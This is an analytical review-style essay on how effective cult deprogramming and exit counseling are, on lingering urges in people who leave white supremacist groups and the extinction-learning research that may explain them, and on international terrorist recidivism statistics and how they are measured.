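These results, which Langone published in 1984, give two success rates for deprogramming: 63% (39 of 62 cases) if success means that the person didn't go back, and 73% (45 of 62) if it means that the person was out by the time of the survey. The higher figure includes six people who initially rejected deprogramming but left later. Counting them as successes is generous but not absurd, since some parents thought that their own desperation had moved their children to come home later.

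Other estimates are similar. An informal count in Montreal found that 8 of 23 people returned to their groups after deprogramming. The sociologist David Bromley's 1988 study of the Unification Church also found an exit rate of about 60%, according to Langone's *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars* (2005). The table compares these results with practitioners' estimates of their own success.

| Source of the figure | Method | Cases | Left the group |
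|---|---|---|---|
| Langone's parents, at first | Forced deprogramming | 62 | 39 (63%) |
| Langone's parents, with later exits | Forced deprogramming | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Montreal count | Deprogramming | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| Bromley | Deprogramming | Unification Church members | About 60% |
| Dubrow-Eichel and colleagues | Deprogramming, exit counseling or both | 15 | 10 (67%) |
| Galen Kelly, deprogrammer | Deprogramming | His own cases | 85% |
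| Kevin Garvey, exit counselor | Exit counseling | His own cases | 75–80% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if Langone's 62 cases had been a random sample, the true rate could have been anything from about 50% to 75%, and they weren't random, since only about 6% of the parents who received the newspaper replied. Those who replied reported lawsuits after ten of the 62 deprogrammings, which Langone thought was far too high to be typical. Parents involved in lawsuits were probably more likely to reply, and since lawsuits usually followed failures, the survey may have made deprogramming look less successful than it was. Parents who didn't reply because they were ashamed of a failure would have had the opposite effect.

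More fundamentally, none of these figures shows that deprogramming caused anyone to leave. Langone made this point himself. Some parents may have acted when their child was about to leave anyway, as Ken perhaps was. In other cases, a week with the family might have been enough without the deprogrammers' arguments. To find out, researchers would have needed to compare the deprogrammed members with similar members whose parents did nothing.

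### How many would have left anyway?

Turnover in these groups was high. The sociologist James Beckford found that about 75% of British recruits to the Unification Church left within a year. Eileen Barker, another sociologist who studied the church, also found high turnover. Her research suggested that samples from cult-awareness organizations understated voluntary departures, because people who left on their own often had no contact with those organizations. Langone later surveyed 308 former members of 101 groups and found that 60% had left without outside help, 13% had gone through deprogramming and 9% had been thrown out.

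Beckford's 75% and Langone's 63% describe people at different stages of membership, so comparing them doesn't show that deprogramming did worse than nothing. Beckford's figure covers new recruits, many of whom probably never settled in. The former members in Langone's survey of parents had spent more than two years in their groups on average, and people who stay that long are presumably less likely to leave in the following year.

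The two figures also cover different lengths of time. If 75% of members left each year at a steady rate, only about 3% would leave in any given eight and a half days, the average length of a deprogramming. Unless parents were extraordinarily good at picking a time when the member was about to leave anyway, deprogramming must have made many people leave sooner than they otherwise would have. It is much less clear how many of them would still have been members five years later without it. If someone would have left within a year anyway, deprogramming only made them leave sooner.

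For others, deprogramming may have delayed an exit. Some members went back more committed than before, because the group had told them to expect persecution and the deprogramming confirmed the warning. One parent in Langone's survey said that the group treated her son as a hero for resisting. *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming*, a 1979 study of 50 members and former members, found that people who had returned to their group after deprogramming differed from the other participants in how long they had belonged and how much they resisted. The result therefore seems to have depended partly on the member, as well as on what the deprogrammers did.

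### Does persuasion do as well?

Exit counselors say persuasion works at least as well as force. In a preface to Giambalvo and colleagues' ethics code, an editor claims that by the mid-1980s many people could see that exit counseling was "at least as effective" as deprogramming. However, the only success rate in the preface is Langone's 63% for deprogramming. Garvey's 75–80% success rate is his own estimate, and Kelly claimed an even higher rate for deprogramming. According to Kent and Szimhart, Bromley found that deprogrammers had begun to notice that gentler methods often worked as well on Unification Church members. This is better evidence because Bromley wasn't selling either service, but it is not a controlled comparison.

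Kent and Szimhart wrote in 2002 that researchers had only the vaguest ideas about what made an intervention succeed, and called for systematic studies of exit counseling.

Comparing success rates could be misleading even if the rates were accurate, because exit counselors see only members who agree to talk. Suppose 100 families try each method. Exit counselors get 60 members to talk, and 75% of those leave, which makes 45 exits. Deprogrammers seize all 100, and 63 leave. Exit counseling then has the higher success rate (75% versus 63%), although deprogramming gets more people out.

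But when an attempt failed, parents who had tried exit counseling would mostly still be on speaking terms with their child, whereas some of the 37 who went back after a deprogramming would have cut their parents off or sued them. In groups with high turnover, staying in touch could matter more than the initial result, because a member who starts to have doubts two years later may need somewhere to go.

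### What leavers come to believe

Former members who left voluntarily often thought well of their old group. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 of them, from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God. He asked them to choose among four descriptions of how they now felt, and 67% chose "wiser for the experience", 9% felt duped or brainwashed, and 7% were angry. Many still felt affection for parts of group life, especially the friendships. Some of those who felt wiser regretted joining, and meant only that they had gained something from a mistake.

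Galanter's *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983) found something similar in 66 people who had left an average of 3.8 years earlier. About a third had had serious emotional problems after leaving, and most of the 66 still felt a notable loyalty to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed had more negative views of the church and had coerced other members into leaving.

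One explanation is that deprogramming taught former members to be hostile. In 1981, Trudy Solomon found that former members who had more contact with anti-cult organizations were more hostile, and she argued that these organizations influenced how they saw their past. Many people outside the organizations held similar views. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey in which 43% of New York residents agreed that it takes brainwashing to move someone from organized religion to a cult.

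Langone and his colleagues replied that hostility toward a former group could lead people to contact organizations that oppose it, rather than result from that contact, since someone who still likes their old group has little reason to get in touch. They added that these organizations may have told former members true things about their groups that they hadn't known.

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for people who were forcibly deprogrammed, since their parents made the choice. But the results could still be biased by who went back to the group. In Langone's survey, 23 of the 62 people did, and a study of former members would miss them until they left again. Those who stayed out were the ones most willing to accept what the deprogrammers had said, so they would probably have been more critical of the group than other leavers even if the deprogrammers had taught them nothing new.

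A former member who coerces others into leaving may also have changed less than it seems. He might deprogram people with the same zeal he once had for recruiting them, much as Martin could obey a party organizer as promptly as he had obeyed the elders. Guilt is another possible motive. One former member told Dubrow-Eichel that she sometimes wanted to get as many people out as she had recruited. Most former members who became deprogrammers did the work only for a while, which fits guilt somewhat better than zeal.

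### Floating

Many people who leave a high-control group briefly return to the state of mind they had in it. They may slip into a trance-like state, hear the group's chants in their head, or feel for an hour as though they still belonged. Former members and counselors call this "floating". In a 1982 survey of more than 400 former members by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, 52% reported it, and 35% said they couldn't stop mental rhythms of chanting, meditation or speaking in tongues. In Langone's survey of 308 former members, 55% reported floating.

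Ken's deprogrammers seem to have watched for it. When he began reminiscing on the third day about the fun of singing and dancing as a devotee, one of the team steered him towards the music he had liked before he joined. When he mentioned his dreams, the team leader warned him not to take them as messages to return.

If floating is what it appears to be, the group's way of thinking is suppressed in these people rather than overwritten, since the old state returns without new teaching even after they have rejected the doctrine. Kent and Szimhart describe a period after deprogramming when people long for the security of the group, and some go back.

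But floating may not always come from an earlier commitment. In 1975 Dubrow-Eichel spent a week at a Unification Church seminary to do research. He opposed the church's doctrine and never joined, but he felt agitated and "spaced-out" on and off for about a month afterwards. The stress of an intense week is a more likely cause than a suppressed belief. Counselors who teach people to expect floating may also lead them to notice it or to call ordinary memories floating. The counselors' influence can't be the whole explanation, because Beckford found nightmares and other disturbing experiences among people who had left the Unification Church without deprogramming.

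Conway and Siegelman reported that deprogrammed members recovered in 14 months on average, compared with 24 for other leavers, and had less than half as many long-term effects. Parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming was good for their children, but the survey didn't assign anyone to deprogramming, and people whose parents had paid for it may have recovered faster because they had more support at home. Many of the participants also had close ties to parents' organizations.

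### Were members brainwashed?

Deprogrammers justified using force by saying that the group had already taken away the member's ability to choose. Holding someone for a week might give them back their freedom if that was true, but otherwise deprogrammers were locking up adults for their religion.

High turnover is the best evidence against the strong version of this claim, that cults remove people's ability to decide. A technique that really did so shouldn't lose most of its recruits within a year. The sociologists Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony called it far-fetched to compare groups with such high dropout rates to prisoner-of-war camps. Robbins's *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"* argues that talk of mind control hides the real conflict, which is that new movements threaten families and other institutions. *Deprogramming: The New Exorcism* (1978), by Shupe, Spielmann and Stigall, compared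 deprogramming itself with thought reform, and a 1979 study of 17 people who had been deprogrammed reached a similar conclusion. The deprogrammers unsettled the member's beliefs, supplied a new account and rewarded the member for accepting it.

Langone replies that few professionals on his side ever held the strong version of the brainwashing claim. He sees brainwashing as a matter of degree, in which groups manipulate people's choices through deception, exhaustion, guilt and dependence, with varying success, but don't turn them into robots. High turnover doesn't refute this weaker claim. Casinos also work hard to keep people playing, even though most people who try one don't become addicted. But the weaker claim is harder to test because it fits whether members stay or leave.

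The two sides disagree less about this weaker version than their vocabulary suggests. Barker distinguishes deception from mind control because deceived people can still decide for themselves, and often leave when they learn the truth. But she accepts that deception can keep people in a group long enough to form strong attachments, which make them more likely to stay. Langone thinks most of his colleagues would agree.

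Neither view easily justifies forced deprogramming. If members can still weigh information, a counselor can offer it without confining them. The hardest cases are members whom the group hides from their families, because counselors can't reach them to talk.

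## What lingers in people who leave white supremacist groups?

Many people who leave white supremacist groups say a song or an argument can still bring back the old feelings, even though they rejected the movement's ideas, often years ago. Former cult members report a similar experience, known as "floating."

Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017) give the most detailed account in *Addicted to Hate*. They interviewed 89 former members of the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups, racist skinhead groups and Christian Identity, a racist religious movement. The 68 men and 21 women had spent three to 21 years as white supremacists. Sixty-nine reported a history of violence, and 39 had been to prison. Each interview lasted at least four hours and covered the person's life from childhood.

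All 89 considered themselves out of the movement, and some had left more than a decade earlier. Leaving was "substantially difficult" for 74 and "not that hard" for the other 15. Thirty-five described hate as a form of addiction, and 62 (70%) reported urges to return to it or some kind of relapse. The last figure combines urges with relapses, so it doesn't show how many people acted on an urge.

One man, whom the researchers call Carter, had lived on the paramilitary compound of a group that taught a racist version of Christianity. He said it took him less than two years to learn to hate and nine years to unlearn it. For years he didn't open a Bible, because he could only read it the way the group had taught him. Those numbers are his estimates from memory, but his trouble with the Bible shows that he stopped believing the group's interpretation long before he could see any other.

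### Flashes and relapses

Simi and colleagues distinguish two types of residue. The first is a momentary flash, in which old thoughts, feelings or bodily reactions come back but the person doesn't act on them. Teddy, a former skinhead, gets goose bumps when he sees a swastika in the background of a war film, even though the film shows the Germans losing.

In a situational relapse, the person briefly behaves like a member again. Bonnie, who had recently left a white supremacist group, went back into a fast-food restaurant to complain about a wrong order and got into an argument with a Mexican worker. She called the woman an ethnic slur, said "White power" and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was so angry that she couldn't remember everything she had said, and afterwards she was ashamed.

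The most common triggers in the published cases are music, images and anger. Melanie, a former member of the American Nazi Party, was sure that a week of white power music would bring back her old mindset. Alicia hadn't listened to the music in years but still had snippets of songs in her head.

Some of these cases are better evidence of residue than others. Many people get songs they dislike stuck in their heads, so a stuck song is weak evidence. Brent, who is married to a Black woman, said he couldn't stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, but he also said the music was good apart from the lyrics. Simi and colleagues treat his listening as involuntary, though he may just enjoy the music. Bonnie's salute is much harder to explain without her years in the movement.

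Many former members talk themselves out of these reactions. Darren, who drives a truck in New Mexico, may start thinking that a driver who cuts him off is probably in the country illegally. He then tells himself to let it go, since the driver may just be having a bad day, and reminds himself that he is "not that guy anymore". Teddy responds by dropping to his knees and praying. He said he had exchanged one idol for another, so some of his apparent change may be the same devotion directed at something new.

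Self-talk doesn't always work, and Bonnie showed little sign of it in her interview. She had left more recently than most, and the researchers also think she lacked another source of self-worth.

### What the interviews can't show

Simi and colleagues found their interviewees through referrals, starting with their own contacts, former members who were already public figures, and organizations such as Life After Hate, which helps people leave the far right. Like other samples of leavers found this way, theirs probably overstates how difficult leaving usually is, though it also omits people who returned permanently.

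The interviewees were describing their pasts from memory, which may be unreliable. They could also draw on a familiar way of talking, since Americans often describe bad behavior as an addiction, which can make people seem less responsible for what they did. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that hate is a clinical addiction. But they argue that the line between a real addiction and a way of talking is less sharp than it seems, because clinicians also diagnose addiction partly by asking people about their urges. This is a fair point about diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the same process in the brain causes both hate and addiction, and the study took no measurements of the brain or body.

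A larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. White Americans who never joined a white supremacist group may also have hostile thoughts about a Mexican driver who cuts them off. Ordinary students in the implicit bias experiments described earlier started with a clear preference for white people. Some of the thoughts Darren has to talk himself out of could therefore come from the society around him.

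The article concludes that transformation is "never complete nor total". This goes beyond the results, since 27 of the 89 former members reported neither urges nor a relapse. *White supremacy can be addictive*, a shorter piece by Simi, Blee and colleagues for a general audience, says that transformation is "rarely complete", which is closer to the results.

Later research by Gaudette, Scrivens and Venkatesh partly supports this picture. They interviewed ten Canadians who had belonged to violent skinhead groups and found that radical beliefs persisted after people left. Such people had disengaged without deradicalizing, whereas Teddy had rejected the cause and still got goose bumps.

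For *White Supremacists Speak*, Speckhard and Ellenberg interviewed thirty former members in 2020 and 2021 and found that people commonly left, went back, or moved between groups. Most had joined to find somewhere to belong, and some never fully accepted the ideology but hid their doubts to keep their friends. If such people feel drawn back, they may miss the company more than the ideology. A founder of Life After Hate, who had stopped believing years before he left, told PBS's *Recovering from Hate* that he had spent twenty years leaving and that "it never really gets easier". To explain why people stay, he described feeling safe in the group. His organization also advised Simi and colleagues, so his testimony isn't entirely independent of their findings.

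### Why a learned reaction might come back

Psychologists have studied the return of old reactions for about a century, mostly in animals. Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock. After a few repetitions, it freezes whenever it hears the tone. Researchers then play the tone many times without the shock until the rat stops freezing, which they call extinction. Extinction doesn't erase the fear, which can return in at least three ways even if the tone is never paired with a shock again.

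| Name | What brings the reaction back | A possible parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Time passes after extinction | A man who has felt no hostility for months wakes up with it |
| Renewal | The animal leaves the setting where extinction took place | A woman gets angry among strangers, far from the people who helped her change |
| Reinstatement | The shock (or reward) comes again on its own | A man feels the old thrill of belonging in a chanting football crowd, and the old hostility returns too |

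The parallels in the last column are guesses, because nobody seems to have tested them on former extremists.

Spontaneous recovery was the first of these that researchers discovered. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, describe the classic experiment, in which dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome because meat powder followed it. The dogs stopped salivating once the powder no longer followed the sound, but after a break of minutes to hours, the metronome made them salivate again.

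In a typical renewal experiment, a rat learns to fear a cue while one background noise is playing, then learns that the cue is safe (extinction) while another is playing. The fear returns when the first noise does, and it can also return in a third setting that is new to the rat. So leaving the setting where extinction happened probably matters more to the fear's return than going back to where the fear began. The original fear carries over to other settings more easily than the lesson that the cue is now safe.

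The psychologist Mark Bouton, who did much of the classic work on renewal, treats spontaneous recovery as a form of renewal in which the passage of time acts as the change of setting. Bouton (2002) also notes that similar principles apply to rewarded actions, such as pressing a lever for food. This makes the research more relevant to white supremacists, because their groups reward hatred with friendship and respect.

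Something similar happens after exposure therapy, in which people with phobias face what they fear until the fear subsides. According to Anselme and Güntürkün, between 19% and 62% of those who benefit later relapse, often because they meet the feared thing somewhere unlike the therapist's office.

If former white supremacists work the same way, Bonnie may have learned to be calm around Mexican people in ordinary situations but not in the middle of a furious argument. Alicia's reaction to white power music may never have gone through extinction at all, because she had avoided the music for years and so had never heard it repeatedly without the excitement that used to go with it. Avoiding old cues keeps people out of trouble, but it may also preserve their reactions to those cues.

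### Does extinction erase anything?

The return of old reactions after extinction shows that at least part of the original learning remains, though extinction could still weaken it. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* cites experiments in which extinction reversed the changes that fear learning had made to the connections between brain cells, and others in which it added a second memory that inhibited the first. Delamater and Westbrook (2013), in *Psychological and Neural Mechanisms of Experimental Extinction*, argue that extinction both partly erases the original learning and adds new inhibition.

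One argument for partial erasure is that reactions that return after extinction are usually weaker than they were before. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* takes this as a sign that extinction changes the original memory as well as creating new learning. But reactions would also return weaker if the original memory were intact and the new learning still partly suppressed it.

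Some researchers have tried to erase fears. Their idea is that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, so new learning during that time might rewrite it. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* describes how Monfils and colleagues reminded rats of a learned fear with a single tone and then began extinction between ten minutes and an hour later. The fear didn't return with time, in a new setting or after another shock. Schiller and colleagues reported similar results in people who had learned to associate colored squares with mild shocks.

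Only a minority of attempts to repeat Schiller's experiment in humans have succeeded, according to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 242 studies. Another version uses propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, straight after the reminder. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) couldn't reproduce their own laboratory's earlier success with this version, though they say other features of their data make the failure hard to interpret.

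There is less evidence on whether old reactions fade over years. In animals, a longer break after extinction makes the reaction return more strongly, but each further round of extinction makes it return more weakly. In rats, the reaction has still returned to some extent after more than a hundred rounds. Anderson and colleagues cite two human studies in which fear returned less strongly after two or four weeks than after one day. In at least one of these, the same people took both tests, so the first test may have acted as another round of extinction.

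In most human experiments, researchers wait only about a day before testing whether the fear has returned. The fear is a reaction to a colored shape, learned in a few minutes, whereas Carter learned to hate over almost two years, through sermons and daily Bible study. These experiments make it plausible that his hatred could survive his rejection of it, but they can't be used to estimate how much of it did.

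### Does pushing a thought away make it worse?

Darren's self-talk would be a bad strategy if trying not to think something made people think it more. This idea comes from an experiment in which Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. Later, when they were allowed to think about anything, they thought about white bears more often than people who had never tried to suppress the thought. Other researchers have also reported this rebound with stereotypes.

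Wegner's explanation was that avoiding a thought involves both an effortful search for something else to think about and an automatic check for the unwanted thought. When the person stops searching, the checking continues and keeps the thought easy to bring to mind.

The evidence for rebound has weakened. In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) reports that three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect, but that between 18% and 46% of the results they covered went in the opposite direction. When the most recent meta-analysis corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. People usually have a thought less often while they are suppressing it, but they may have it more often if they also have to concentrate on something else.

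Another kind of experiment gives more encouraging results. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. On a later test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they weren't shown again. But these experiments test memory for words, so they don't show that people can give up a hatred the same way.

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* tested suppression on people's own fears. Three months after training, the fears people had practiced suppressing hadn't rebounded, even though some had been intense. But they were no longer fading more than fears people hadn't practiced suppressing, so the specific benefit of suppression seems to have worn off.

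Most of these studies also don't test exactly what Darren does. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that people told not to think of a white bear might block the thought, think of a pink elephant or repeat a tune in their heads. Darren goes further and replaces his first explanation of the other man's driving with a kinder one. This research doesn't suggest that doing so should backfire, but it does suggest that self-talk is most likely to fail when someone is busy or upset, which is also when former members seem to need it most.

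### Is an unwanted impulse a value?

Jackson had left the movement more than fifteen years earlier and become involved in civil rights activism when he heard that his daughter was seeing a Latino man. He told her that she couldn't, because of the "bloodline", and shouted until she cried. About half an hour later he realized what he had done and was disgusted with himself. It isn't obvious whether racial purity was still one of his values.

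There is a good case that it wasn't. Values are supposed to guide choices, and most of what we know about Jackson's choices since he left suggests that he no longer holds the group's values. A man who gave up smoking ten years ago may crave a cigarette at a party, but nobody would conclude that he values smoking. If he goes home early to avoid temptation, his leaving is better evidence of his values than the craving is. Likewise, when Darren has a hostile thought and overrules it, the overruling is better evidence of his values than the thought. His effort even strengthens that evidence, because people don't usually struggle for years for something they don't care about.

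On the other hand, we often judge what people value by what they do without thinking. If a woman runs into the road to pull a stranger's child away from a car, we say she cares about children without asking whether she deliberated first. To be consistent, if we count automatic kindness, we should also count automatic hostility. What Jackson said also matters because he said it to his daughter, even though he disowned it within the hour.

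People still in the movement also give us a reason to count rejected impulses as values. Speckhard and Ellenberg found that some members began to doubt their beliefs after good experiences with people they had learned to hate. A skinhead might like a Black coworker, be ashamed of it and try to stop. If a rejected impulse can never be a value, we can learn nothing about his values from his friendliness. Most people would say it showed a better side of him. They may be right, but they may also say so because they approve of friendliness, and their approval is no reason to think the friendliness was more truly his than the hatred.

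This disagreement is partly about the word "value". One way to make progress is to ask how much the impulse affects what the person does. Teddy's goose bumps don't affect what he does, so by this test they aren't a value, although they suggest that some of his old attachment survives. Jackson's reaction did, and it came with a reason he had learned in the movement. An old value guided his behavior for half an hour, until he thought it over. A questionnaire would probably have missed it, because he could have honestly said that he believed in equality. If he had needed a year to see what was wrong, and his daughter had broken off the relationship in the meantime, it would be much harder to call his reaction just an unwanted impulse.

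## How often do convicted terrorists return to terrorism?

In most countries with figures, between 1% and 5% of convicted terrorists are later convicted of terrorism again. The most recent count, *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026), found that 10 of 407 people convicted of terrorism (2.5%) had a second terrorism conviction. In all, 76 of the 407 (18.7%) had a new conviction of any kind, most often for a driving offense.

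Reconviction covers far fewer kinds of relapse than former white supremacists described. Bonnie's Nazi salute in a restaurant, for example, would probably never have led to a court case. Some researchers therefore count reengagement, a return to terrorist activity after a break, whether or not it leads to a conviction.

### Belgium's criminal records

Belgium's central criminal record lists 657 people aged sixteen or over with a terrorism conviction between 2006 and 2024. Vande Velde and Mine dropped 42 because too many dates were missing, and another 208 because courts had tried them in their absence. Most of the remaining 407 were men, and their median age at the time of the offense was 25. Nearly half already had a criminal record, usually for traffic offenses or theft.

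The reoffending rate was 19% after the researchers left out the 208 people tried in their absence. Only 5 of those 208 had a later conviction, so including them would have lowered the rate to 13% (81 of 615 people). But some of the 208 had probably died or stayed abroad, and someone who died in Syria in 2016 shouldn't be counted as having given up crime.

For just over half of the 76 reoffenders, the first new offense was a traffic offense serious enough to go before a court. For 13% it was a violent crime against a person, and for 9% it was terrorism.

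A simple percentage counts someone convicted in 2010, who had fourteen years to reoffend, the same as someone convicted in 2023, who had one. Vande Velde and Mine therefore used survival analysis. For each period after conviction, they calculated what share of the people who were still covered by the records and had not yet reoffended did so in that period. Multiplying together the shares who did not reoffend gives the probability of going, say, five years without reoffending. By this method, slightly more than 20% committed a new offense of any kind within five years of their conviction, and very few did so after that.

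The study counted time from conviction, however, and the records don't show when anyone left prison. Many of the 407 had short or suspended sentences, and about a fifth got no prison sentence, so the early reoffenders were probably mostly people convicted of lesser offenses, while some of the most serious offenders were still in prison. New offenses also take time to reach the record. On average, 1.6 years passed between a new offense and the conviction for it, and none of the 80 people convicted since 2022 had a new offense on record. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

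An earlier version of the study, which ended in 2020, found 1.1% terrorist recidivism and 9.9% general recidivism. Both figures rose partly because more time had passed and partly because the earlier version included people tried in their absence. Ten cases in 407 is also so small a count that, even with perfect records, it is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.5%.

### Other countries

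*The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) provides the best-known American figures. It follows people convicted of terrorism-related offenses since September 11, 2001. By 2018, 4 of the 247 who had left prison or otherwise returned to the community had reoffended (1.6%). By 2020, 11 of 354 had (3.1%). Some of that increase came from better information. For example, one woman had stolen groceries years earlier, but her town had only recently put its records online.

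Hodwitz counted any crime, so the American 3.1% cannot be compared directly with the Belgian 2.5%. The eleven Americans who reoffended committed offenses such as forgery, drug crimes, domestic violence and driving without a license while on parole. Only one case had a possible link to terrorism. The man had originally smuggled people for profit, including members of Hezbollah, and he went back to smuggling after his release. The American figure for terrorist recidivism after release is therefore zero or one of 354, depending on whether his case counts.

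General recidivism was six times as high in Belgium as in the United States. Belgians convicted of terrorism may break the law more often, but the American rate may also be too low, because Hodwitz had to compile cases from court records and news reports, which could easily omit a drunk-driving conviction in a small town.

The table adds other results that Hodwitz cites. Where a wider and a narrower definition give different rates, it shows both.

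| Place | People counted | Period | What counted as a return | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 407 people convicted of terrorism | 2006–2024 | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% |
| Belgium, earlier count | 557 convicted jihadists | 1990–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 2.3% |
| | | | The same, plus known or suspected reengagement | 4.8% |
| United States | 354 people released | 2001–2020 | Any new crime | 3.1% |
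| Netherlands | 189 people in a reintegration program | 2012–2018 | Any new offense | Just under 6% |
| | | | Terrorism only | 4.2% |
| Spain | 199 jihadists | 2004–2018 | Return to terrorism, in prison or afterwards | About 7% |
| England and Wales | 196 people released | 2013–2019 | New terrorism conviction | 3.1% (6 people) |
| Northern Ireland | 453 people released in 1998 | 13 years | Rearrest | About 5% |
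| | | | Return to custody over terrorism | 2.2% |
| Guantanamo Bay | 729 people released | To 2019 | Confirmed reengagement | About 17% |
| | | | Confirmed or suspected reengagement | About 31% |

Many people compare these rates with those for ordinary criminals, 30% to 60% of whom reoffend within three to five years, according to Hodwitz. The figure for ordinary criminals covers any new offense, so comparing it with terrorist recidivism, which counts only new terrorist offenses, makes terrorists seem less likely to reoffend than they are. The fairer Belgian figure is the 20% or so who committed any new offense within five years. It is still low, though some of those people spent part of the five years in prison.

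The Guantanamo figures are high partly because they come from intelligence assessments, which don't require a trial. Most of the detainees had never been convicted of anything, so some of those counted as returning to terrorism may not have been involved in it before.

### The high figures

Terrorism offenders in Jerusalem reoffended more often than ordinary offenders, according to Israeli prison service data in *Crime and Terror* (Hasisi, Carmel and colleagues, 2019). But *Terrorist recidivism in Israel* (Carmel, Wolfowicz and colleagues, 2020), by some of the same researchers, used a larger Israeli dataset covering 2004 to 2017 and found that "security offenders", a broad category of people whose offenses the authorities linked to terrorism, had a lower recidivism rate than Israeli criminals in general. This Israeli research also produced a recidivism figure of about 60% within five years,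 but it counts people who returned to prison, possibly for offenses unrelated to terrorism.

American figures can be high too. In *Risk and Rehabilitation*, Jensen and LaFree studied more than 1,800 people who had been in custody or on probation for extremist crimes between 1990 and 2022, and found that about 18% had reoffended. The rate was 26.4% for people prosecuted by state or local authorities and 13.1% for those prosecuted in federal courts. Of the reoffenders, 72%, or about 13% of the whole group, had committed a new extremist crime, some of them alongside an ordinary one. That 13% is far higher than any rate in Hodwitz's data.

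The two American studies cover different people. Hodwitz studied people with terrorism-related convictions and an average sentence of 12.5 years, most of them linked to organizations such as al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and Hezbollah. Jensen and LaFree included anyone punished for an extremist crime, and American authorities prosecute many such crimes under ordinary state laws. Someone who serves a year for a racist assault is free much sooner than someone convicted of helping al-Qaeda.

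*New data shows risk of recidivism high among extremists*, from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, describes 300 Americans who eventually gave up violent extremism. Nearly half of them had committed several ideologically motivated offenses before giving it up. That group would include a man who set fire to two buildings in one month before anyone arrested him, so the figure doesn't measure how many extremists offend again after a conviction.

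The highest rate comes from a study of memoirs. In *Returning to the Fight*, Altier, Boyle and Horgan (2019) studied 185 separate periods of involvement in terrorism, described in 87 autobiographies by members of more than seventy terrorist groups. They found that terrorists returned to terrorism about as often as ordinary criminals reoffend, except when a whole group had chosen to disarm. Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, puts their figure at 64.6% and rejects it. He argues that the memoirs are unrepresentative and that the share of returners in a sample is not the same as the chance that a terrorist will return. He also doubts that there is a single worldwide population of terrorists for such a sample to represent.

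The first two objections are closely connected. A commander who went to prison, escaped and fought again has more to write about than a man who collected money for a year and quit, so returners will be overrepresented among authors. If only 5% of terrorists returned, returners would have to be about 35 times as likely as the others to write a memoir for 64.6% of authors to be returners. If 20% returned, they would have to be about seven times as likely. Sageman is surely right about the direction of the bias, but it would have to be very large for the true rate to be 5%. Some of the gap probably exists because memoirs cover many years and can include returns that the police never discovered.

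Altier, Boyle and Horgan had already offered reasons for the high rate in their sample. They replied to Sageman in *On Re-engagement and Risk Factors* (Boyle, Altier and Horgan, 2021), which Vande Velde and Mine cite as one of the few works in which researchers warn that low official rates may be underestimates.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of denominator can change the reoffending rate. Suppose a country has convicted 400 people of terrorism, and 12 of them, or 3%, are later convicted of it again. If 160 of the 400 are dead, abroad or still in prison, only 240 have had a chance to reoffend at home, and the rate among them is 5%. If all 12 are among the 120 people who have been free for at least five years, the rate in that group is 10%. A newspaper could report any of these rates. The Spanish count in the table includes jihadists who died and could not have returned to terrorism.

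Reconviction figures also leave out some of the worst cases. Usman Khan, who killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall, and Sudesh Amman, who attacked people in Streatham, don't count as reconvicted because the police shot them dead. Khan left prison during the period that the England and Wales figure covers. Counting him would presumably raise that figure from six people out of 196 to seven, or 3.6%.

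A count of convicted terrorists who are later convicted of terrorism again would miss Elton Simpson. In 2010 American authorities accused him of lying to the FBI about plans to join the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. The judge didn't think the prosecution had proved the link to a terrorist group, convicted him only of lying, and gave him probation. In 2015 Simpson and another man opened fire at an anti-Islam event in Texas, wounded a guard and died there, so Simpson was never convicted of the attack. To reduce this problem, *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers*, which examines twelve alleged jihadist plots and attacks, also covers people whose earlier convictions seem related to extremism.

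Starting from attacks, as that article does, gives a more alarming impression than starting from prison releases. If 200 people leave prison and six return to terrorism, 97% have stayed out of it. But if the country had only twenty plots and attacks in those years, and each of the six was behind a different one, former prisoners would be behind 30% of them. A government has reasons to care about both figures.

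Supervision makes low reoffending rates harder to interpret. About 78% of the people in Hodwitz's data were sentenced to supervised release, for an average of 7.7 years. She doubts that they are hiding much terrorism, since officers caught one person for using a computer and another for driving without a license. Her argument about detection is good, but her conclusion that strict release conditions are unwarranted follows less easily. Most of these people were under supervision when they stayed out of trouble, so the data can't show what they would have done without it. Supervision also doesn't always prevent attacks. According to ICCT's *Re Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (2020), officers had Amman under close surveillance when he stabbed two people, ten days after his release.

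The British government responded to the two attacks with an emergency law that keeps convicted terrorists in prison for longer. In Belgium, people with sentences of more than five years had much lower recidivism, but Vande Velde and Mine think this is mostly because they were still in prison. Longer sentences may also reduce recidivism because people are older when released. The Americans in Hodwitz's data were on average 33 when convicted, so many would be in their forties after serving a typical sentence.

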